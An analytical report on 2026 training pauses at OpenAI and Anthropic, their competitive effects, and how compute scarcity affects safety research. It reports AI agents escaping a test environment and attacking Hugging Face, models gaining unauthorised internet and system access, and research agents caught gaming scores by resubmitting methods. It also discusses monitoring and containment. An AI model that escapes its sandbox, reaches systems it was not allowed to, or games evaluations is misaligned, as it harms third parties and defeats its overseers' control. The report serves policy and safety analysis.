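OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work during 2026 while competitors carried on. No frontier developer has lost its chip supply for two years, so these pauses come closest to showing directly how an interruption affects the race.

### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's halts began in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant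 to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic also had halts that summer, which it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

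| Developer | What it stopped | When | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February | June |
| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models with code or internet tools | July | In stages over the following weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
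| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Announced 31 August | After several weeks, for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Open-ended |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November | January 2027 at the earliest |
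| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | When it can detect misuse better |

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping. That date is probably a mistake, because the Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September in its September report on the pause.

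The incident was a small one in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a common data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks a competitor relying on its public statements could have thought training was still on hold.

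The evidence that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes from press reports. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) repeats the explanation that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns during testing.

### Hardware kept arriving

A developer that pauses by choice can still take delivery of chips, so its model is delayed by less than the length of the pause. If its compute doubles every six months, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, it has about 4% more after 11 days and 17% more after six weeks. Suppose Anthropic's postponed run would have taken 90 days on the chips it had in November. With 17% more compute in January, it would take 77 days, so the model would be about four weeks late instead of six. If a chip shortage had stopped deliveries, the run would still take 90 days and the model would be the full six weeks late.

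Anthropic also kept its smaller research projects going. Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that these projects will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News.

OpenAI kept building too. Around the time of its August pause, it joined a data-centre project in Pike County, Ohio, with a planned capacity of about 8 gigawatts, according to its policy newsletter, *pacing our model development*. The big cloud companies also did not act as if the race were ending, and their capital spending kept rising steeply in the quarter that contained most of OpenAI's halts.

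### What competitors released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Anthropic was paused in November, when it should have been starting its next pretraining run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber early that month, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the 9th. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, its fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

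These dates show that competitors didn't slow down to match a paused rival. They are poor evidence that anyone sped up to exploit the pause, because a model released in November must have started training long before. Anthropic first disclosed its delay on 26 October, in the filing for its share sale, 23 days before Neon appeared. A competitor that reacted by ordering more chips or moving staff into capability research would see few results until 2027.

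The pauses withheld little from customers, who see the effect of a training pause only when the next model is late. Both of OpenAI's training pauses affected future models, and it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

Competitors' statements showed more willingness to slow down than their actions did. Musk backed Amodei's September proposal, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed a "deliberate pace". Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other labs, but that some labs might refuse, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Amodei most wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, but a Google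 manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of it.

Some large companies had already become less interested in being first. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) points out that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with others leading. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from frontier models without having to build them. Their attitude is due more to those investments and the cost of frontier models than to anyone's pause.

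### Users and shareholders

OpenAI had too many customers for its chips that autumn. On 11 September, between its two training pauses, it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company that turns away subscribers at that price isn't yet being hurt by losing customers to rivals. OpenAI could even use a research pause to serve more customers, if the idle chips were suitable. Its revenue forecast for the last quarter of 2026 also doesn't suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

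The sign-up freeze raises doubt about how much of the slowdown OpenAI chose. In August, Siegler listed the cynical explanations then circulating, including that the labs had run out of compute or wanted to limit spending before going public. OpenAI was short of capacity in September, but a shortage of chips for customers would not require it to stop evaluating its models or to rebuild its research environments. The flaws its agents found were also real enough that outside software makers patched them.

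Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded restraint, since index funds were also buying that day and careful investors already knew about the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the October filing said Anthropic had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it from theft.

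The share sale is better evidence than the price jump, because investors bought the new shares more than three weeks after the company had told them about the delay. They evidently didn't think six weeks would be fatal to its growth. They might react differently to a six-month delay, or to a second delay while Google pulled ahead.

### What it cost to pause

OpenAI has said twice that pausing hurt it. In August it wrote that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November it said that the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in making its losses sound large, and neither statement gives a figure in dollars or months of lost progress.

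Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the American developers are to each other. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would use up almost half its lead. OpenAI's 11 days would use up 12% of a lead that size.

A developer that pauses also loses more progress each week when progress is faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, so the equivalent delay could be anywhere from 8 to 18 weeks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

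OpenAI now monitors training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools, and this overhead will last longer than any of the company's pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power those runs use. With compute doubling every six months, a developer needs about seven weeks of growth to make up for a 20% overhead. For the work it covers, monitoring sets OpenAI back about as much as the postponed run set Anthropic back, and rivals that don't monitor avoid this delay. In Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Altman accepts that progress should be slower because of such overhead and says that no competitive pressure in America should justify recklessness.

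### The essays of 30 November

Amodei's position changed over the year. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that investing in safety was not enough and that capabilities had to improve more slowly. In November, Anthropic announced a delay that didn't depend on anyone else, and Amodei asked Congress to make other companies slow down too.

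In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. His position on the race with China has not changed. He wants to slow down while staying ahead, and he continues to support export controls.

Amodei calls his theory of how one company can change the others a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful developer can give careless rivals a reason to change by taking their best recruits, without a law or treaty.

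Amodei admits that setting an example works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the benefit doesn't justify the speedup. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei also concedes. If so, Anthropic could give up its lead and keep most of its influence. Whether the company believes this will become clearer if its delay ever makes it lose first place.

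Amodei wants the law to require a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build its successors, and Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version. If a developer trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would leave it working with its previous best model about 15% of the time. A 90-day wait would keep it one generation behind almost permanently, which would substantially change the race. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks that it waits the 14 days, and that the company decides what counts as exempt safety work.

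Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News describes their proposed limit on superintelligence as a system of tiers, in which a company must show it can handle the risks of the next tier before moving up. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

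OpenAI proposes measuring a model's general ability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admits that developers calculate the score differently, so they would need to agree on a method before a limit based on it could be applied consistently across companies.

The two leaders still see competition as useful because, they say, it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They add that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They also want common safety rules, because otherwise a cautious company would lose out to reckless ones. So even after two training pauses, OpenAI describes the race incentive much as it appears in formal models. The company hopes that common rules will remove this incentive and doesn't claim that its own restraint already has.

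### The charge of self-interest

Critics of both companies think the calls for restraint serve the people making them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating labs with large legal teams would let those incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out. He also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who would control it. Tech Trenches counts how often Anthropic's warnings have come near a product launch or financing event, but concedes that this can't prove the timing was deliberate.

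A leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress is stronger evidence for the critics. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This is a much weaker check than the one Amodei described six weeks later. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws.

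The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is how companies capture their regulators. He thinks they do it slowly and mostly in private, whereas the argument over AI is open and much of the public distrusts the industry. The leaked bill weakens his point a little because it was a private document, though it became public before Congress could act on it.

Self-interest matters less than the critics suppose. If restraint brings a company better recruits, friendlier regulators or calmer shareholders, it has a selfish reason to keep holding back, which may last longer than a noble one. A more serious problem is that the company may get these benefits just by announcing a pause, even if it gives nothing up. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original November schedule and may not learn when pretraining begins. Even Tech Trenches believes that something in the schedule moved, because a false statement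 in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival would want stronger proof before delaying its own training run.

### An uneven delay, and a mild one

A chip shortage would constrain every developer, whereas each pause in 2026 held back one company and left the others free to train. The pauses therefore offer only weak evidence, and only about delays that affect developers unevenly. In Li Gan's race model, labs ease off when one of them commits to doing almost no capability research. The release record shows no sign of that response. But the model assumes a lasting commitment that rivals can see, and no lab would change its research plan because a competitor had stopped for 11 days.

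The pauses also differed from a drought because they came with alarming news. OpenAI paused because its agents had attacked another company or reached the internet, and those incidents frightened people at other labs too. Altman and Nadella may have spoken in favour of pacing because of the danger, Amodei's argument or pressure from staff, and the pause itself may have had no influence on them.

Developers treated their halts as interruptions to programmes they meant to resume. OpenAI restarted as soon as it judged its research environments secure, and Anthropic set a provisional restart date. Neither company gave up a planned model generation, except possibly GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had already trained. Developers would probably treat a shortage the same way, though they would have less choice about when to resume.

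### A changed incentive or a postponed run

A pause would show that incentives had changed only if the developer could have gone ahead. It would need to have the chips, have finished any urgent repairs, and face no legal barrier. A rival would also have to be moving ahead, since a developer loses little by waiting when everyone else is waiting too. If the developer still postponed its training run, and a competitor responded with a comparable delay instead of a launch, the rewards of speed would have changed for both.

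Anthropic could face part of this test in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress on safety. If he extends it while Google or OpenAI takes a clear lead, he will have accepted a much larger loss than six weeks. If pretraining starts on schedule, it will be unclear whether Anthropic met its standard or decided that waiting longer would put it too far behind.

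How Anthropic uses its chips after the restart should be more revealing. Training, research and internal use, including safety research, took at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Outsiders can track that share because Anthropic, as a listed company, has to keep publishing accounts. If the share rises well above 66% once the run begins, the company is probably making up for lost time. If it falls and stays down for several quarters while rivals release stronger models, Anthropic will have made a lasting choice to go more slowly.

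## Whether safety research gains ground while compute is scarce

Amodei argues for a slower pace because safety researchers could use the extra time. A chip shortage would give them time, but it would also limit the experiments they can run. Safety research gains ground only if the shortage slows it less than it slows capability research, and some kinds of safety work need far more chips than others.

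### What safety work needs

Theory and policy work need people but hardly any compute. A researcher with a laptop can work out what evidence would show that a model is safe, or draft a rule for auditors. A compute shortage might even help this work if it leaves capability researchers with time to spare.

Safety researchers test how existing models behave under pressure, try to trick them into breaking their rules, and examine their internal calculations. This work uses some chips that could serve customers, but a shortage also gives researchers more time with each model before a stronger one replaces it. They would have plenty to find, since Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't alert it to misalignment as severe as its 2026 hacking incidents revealed. It has since added a test, which researchers can run on existing models, that gives a model a badly configured hacking exercise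 with no permitted solution.

Experiments on frontier models are more exposed to a shortage. To learn whether a safety method works at full scale, a developer has to train a full-scale model with it, on machines that could be training its next product. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to his race model, that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Managers can therefore move chips into or out of safety research whenever they like.

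### Research run by AI agents

AI agents can now do some safety research, which takes chips both to run the agents and to run their experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that were given ten known problems to fix, such as deception and flattery. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes using one Nvidia H200 chip, and used the score to plan its next attempt.

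The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Cheating was also caught in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

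This work could continue through almost any compute shortage. The agents tried 1,601 methods, which at 30 minutes each comes to about 800 hours of training on one chip, or a day on 34 chips. Scoring the results took further compute. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so it would still be cheaper if scarcity raised its price tenfold. An earlier Anthropic project cost more but was still small. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents used 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute on a safety problem and closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

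Fixing a larger model takes more compute. In another test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions, each of which required fine-tuning and auditing a frontier model. With the best solution, the model scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

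Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, could therefore improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. A compute shortage would make this worse by pushing researchers to study failures that show up quickly in small models.

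### How much compute safety gets

In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its compute for AI research and development on safety, and 12% of the portion that went to AI-driven research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Gan cautions that the 6% figure relies on best-effort labels. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year did not go to serving paying customers, so safety's share of the total was perhaps 4%. The company has not disclosed its spending on safety research.

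Even if a company keeps its promise of compute for safety, the promised amount can also become a smaller share of its total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, a fifth of the original stock is little more than 1% of the total after two years. If compute stopped growing completely, a fixed promise would remain the same share of the total.

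A developer could take compute from safety during a shortage, but its capability research would gain little. If Anthropic moved safety's whole 6% into capability research, that research would have about 6% more compute. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would then go about 3% faster, saving roughly three weeks over two years.

Selling the compute to customers would be more tempting. If the 4% of compute used for safety had earned the same $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent as Anthropic's customer compute in early 2026, Anthropic's revenue would have been about 15% higher. The real gain would be smaller, but it would still matter to a developer short of cash.

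In a new paper, Gan considers where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays better models. In his baseline, customers lose less in services if the compute comes from capability research, once that research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest it is above that threshold, though the 73% figure includes free users and other internal work.

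Gan also finds that safety work is worth more when done early, because what researchers learn protects every later model. If the compute for safety comes from customers, a constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe in his scenario from 75% to 58%. A share of 25.8% early on, falling to 5% later, lowers it to 52% and leaves customers no worse off than the constant share does. Part of this advantage depends on compute growth, because a large share takes fewer chips early on, when the lab has few. If growth stopped, that part would disappear, but what researchers learned early would still protect later models.

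### Two years of learning on a fixed stock

Gan's model treats safety knowledge as a stock that lowers hazard. At the ordinary safety share of 5%, each month adds 0.086 to the stock. For a model of a given capability:

hazard after *t* months ÷ hazard at the start = e^(−0.086 × *m* × *t*)

Here *m* is the speed of learning relative to normal:

*m* = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a lab learns from studying models it has already deployed. With ordinary learning, *m* is 1, and the hazard falls to about 13% of its original level over 24 months. If safety research loses all its dedicated compute, *m* falls to 0.5 and the hazard falls only to about 36%. Doubling safety research's share of compute to 10% would reduce the hazard to about 8%.

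These inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the monthly rate so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and both figures are judgements taken from the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute.

The models already in use remain dangerous during a halt. Under Gan's formulas, they carry a risk of about 0.2% a month at the start of the takeoff and 5% a month halfway up the capability scale, before further safety learning reduces it. Gan doesn't calculate 24-month halts, but his formulas give these chances of catastrophe over the whole takeoff:

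| What happens | Safety keeps its 5% share | Safety loses its dedicated compute for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 75% | Not applicable |
| All capability research stops for 24 months at the start | 18% | 41% |
| All capability research stops for 24 months halfway up the scale | 64% | 78% |
| New chips stop for 24 months at the start, and research continues on installed ones | 60% | 91% |

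The last row is closest to the reference case of a 24-month stop in Taiwan. In it, labs keep half their compute on capability research, so models continue to improve while the chip supply is frozen. The shortage makes the takeoff somewhat safer if safety research keeps its share of compute, but more dangerous than uninterrupted growth if it loses that share. Even a complete halt raises the risk slightly if it comes halfway up the scale and safety research has no compute, because people live with dangerous models for two years while learning slowly.

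The first column depends on the generous assumption that safety learning responds to safety's *share* of compute, while capability research responds to the *amount*. Under that assumption, freezing the chip supply slows capability research without slowing safety research. If the dedicated half of safety learning also depended on the amount, with the same square-root returns, 24 months of normal compute growth would have cut the hazard at a given capability to about 4%, compared with 13% on a frozen stock. The shortage would then slow safety research considerably too. The share assumption is harmless for theory, which doesn't depend much on either quantity, but the amount is probably the more accurate measure for experiments on frontier models.

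### When compute becomes more expensive

A partial shortage raises the price of compute, and developers then choose how much to buy and what to use it for. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that split their compute between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race. Safety raises its odds of avoiding a disaster, which would cost every developer:

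performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* are constants, and α and β measure how well each kind of work responds to compute. The variable θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. For identical developers, expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

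When safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, and the split between them stays the same, scarcer compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than 1. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1, and compute becomes so expensive that it can buy only a quarter as much. Its performance halves. The loss of safety compute alone would also halve its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the weaker system is easier to make safe. If θ is 1.5, the benefit of a weaker system outweighs the loss of safety compute, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 85%. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 74%.

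Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Anthropic's observation that monitoring becomes harder as models advance suggests that θ is positive, but a positive θ isn't enough to show that expensive compute would help.

Unequal prices complicate the result. Jensen and colleagues find that a developer with a large enough price advantage becomes very safe, because its rival can't compete and it can afford to spend heavily on precautions. But a small advantage can reduce safety when θ isn't too low. Long-term contracts for memory could create such an advantage by protecting one developer from a price rise that its rival must pay. Developers in the model can't enter or leave the race, so it doesn't cover what happens if the higher price drives one out.

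### Whether algorithms keep advancing

Safety research could keep its pace and still gain no ground if capability research kept its pace too. It plausibly would, because researchers can test many ideas for better algorithms on small models, and a shortage raises the reward for getting more out of each chip. The cheap agents that searched for safety methods in August could also search for more efficient training methods. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that compute prices may be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to chip supply. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, no shortage, however long, makes racing firms pause if capability advances as fast as safety throughout.

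The counterargument is that research on algorithms also needs chips. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, says that present trends point to an AI that could develop its own successor, "given enough compute". The Decoder reports that in the company's scenario of full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace of progress. In Gan's calibration, a lab's growing stock of chips would normally quadruple its research capacity over 24 months. If that stock were frozen for the same period, a model of the same capability would end it doing research only a quarter as fast as it otherwise would have.

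The reply is convincing about large training runs but weaker about small experiments. Capability research would probably slow but not stop, and nobody knows whether it would slow more than safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety. The two are also hard to separate because some safety research makes models more capable. Gan finds that uncertainty about this spillover matters more for planning than uncertainty about how productive safety research is.

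### Who moves to safety work

After three incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic chose to interrupt its work and published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When it confirmed that it would resume testing its models, it also said it was seconding 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

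Those engineers were moving to security, which includes keeping models contained and protecting them from theft. That work makes an accident less likely, but no one learns from it how to build a model with better goals. So the transfer is good evidence that a developer can move many people quickly, but weak evidence that a pause speeds up alignment research.

A shortage would give Anthropic less reason to make the same move. Its engineers had urgent security problems to fix that summer. Lotz reports that the company also decided in November to delay training so it could do safety and security work, although no new incident had prompted the decision. A company that has run out of chips has a different urgent problem, and engineers who can serve more customers with the same hardware or train models with less compute become more valuable to it. In thezvi's reading of its share filing, Anthropic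 plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The November delay is some evidence against that reading, but the company chose it while it still had plenty of chips on order.

Safety research might gain more if companies lent it capability researchers who were waiting for a postponed training run. Chen and colleagues say that human researchers' time still limits progress on alignment failures. Capability researchers have many of the right skills, and moving them during the wait would disrupt their employer's other work less than usual. The best time to do this would be early in a shortage, before managers had reorganised their research around the chips they had. A recent incident that frightened managers would also help, since it would give them a reason to choose safety over efficiency.

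Anthropic's 6% is a baseline for later comparison. If the company published an updated figure during a shortage, a higher share would mean more chips for safety, as long as total research compute hadn't shrunk. If Anthropic had moved much of its research compute to paying customers, the share could rise even though safety researchers had fewer chips.
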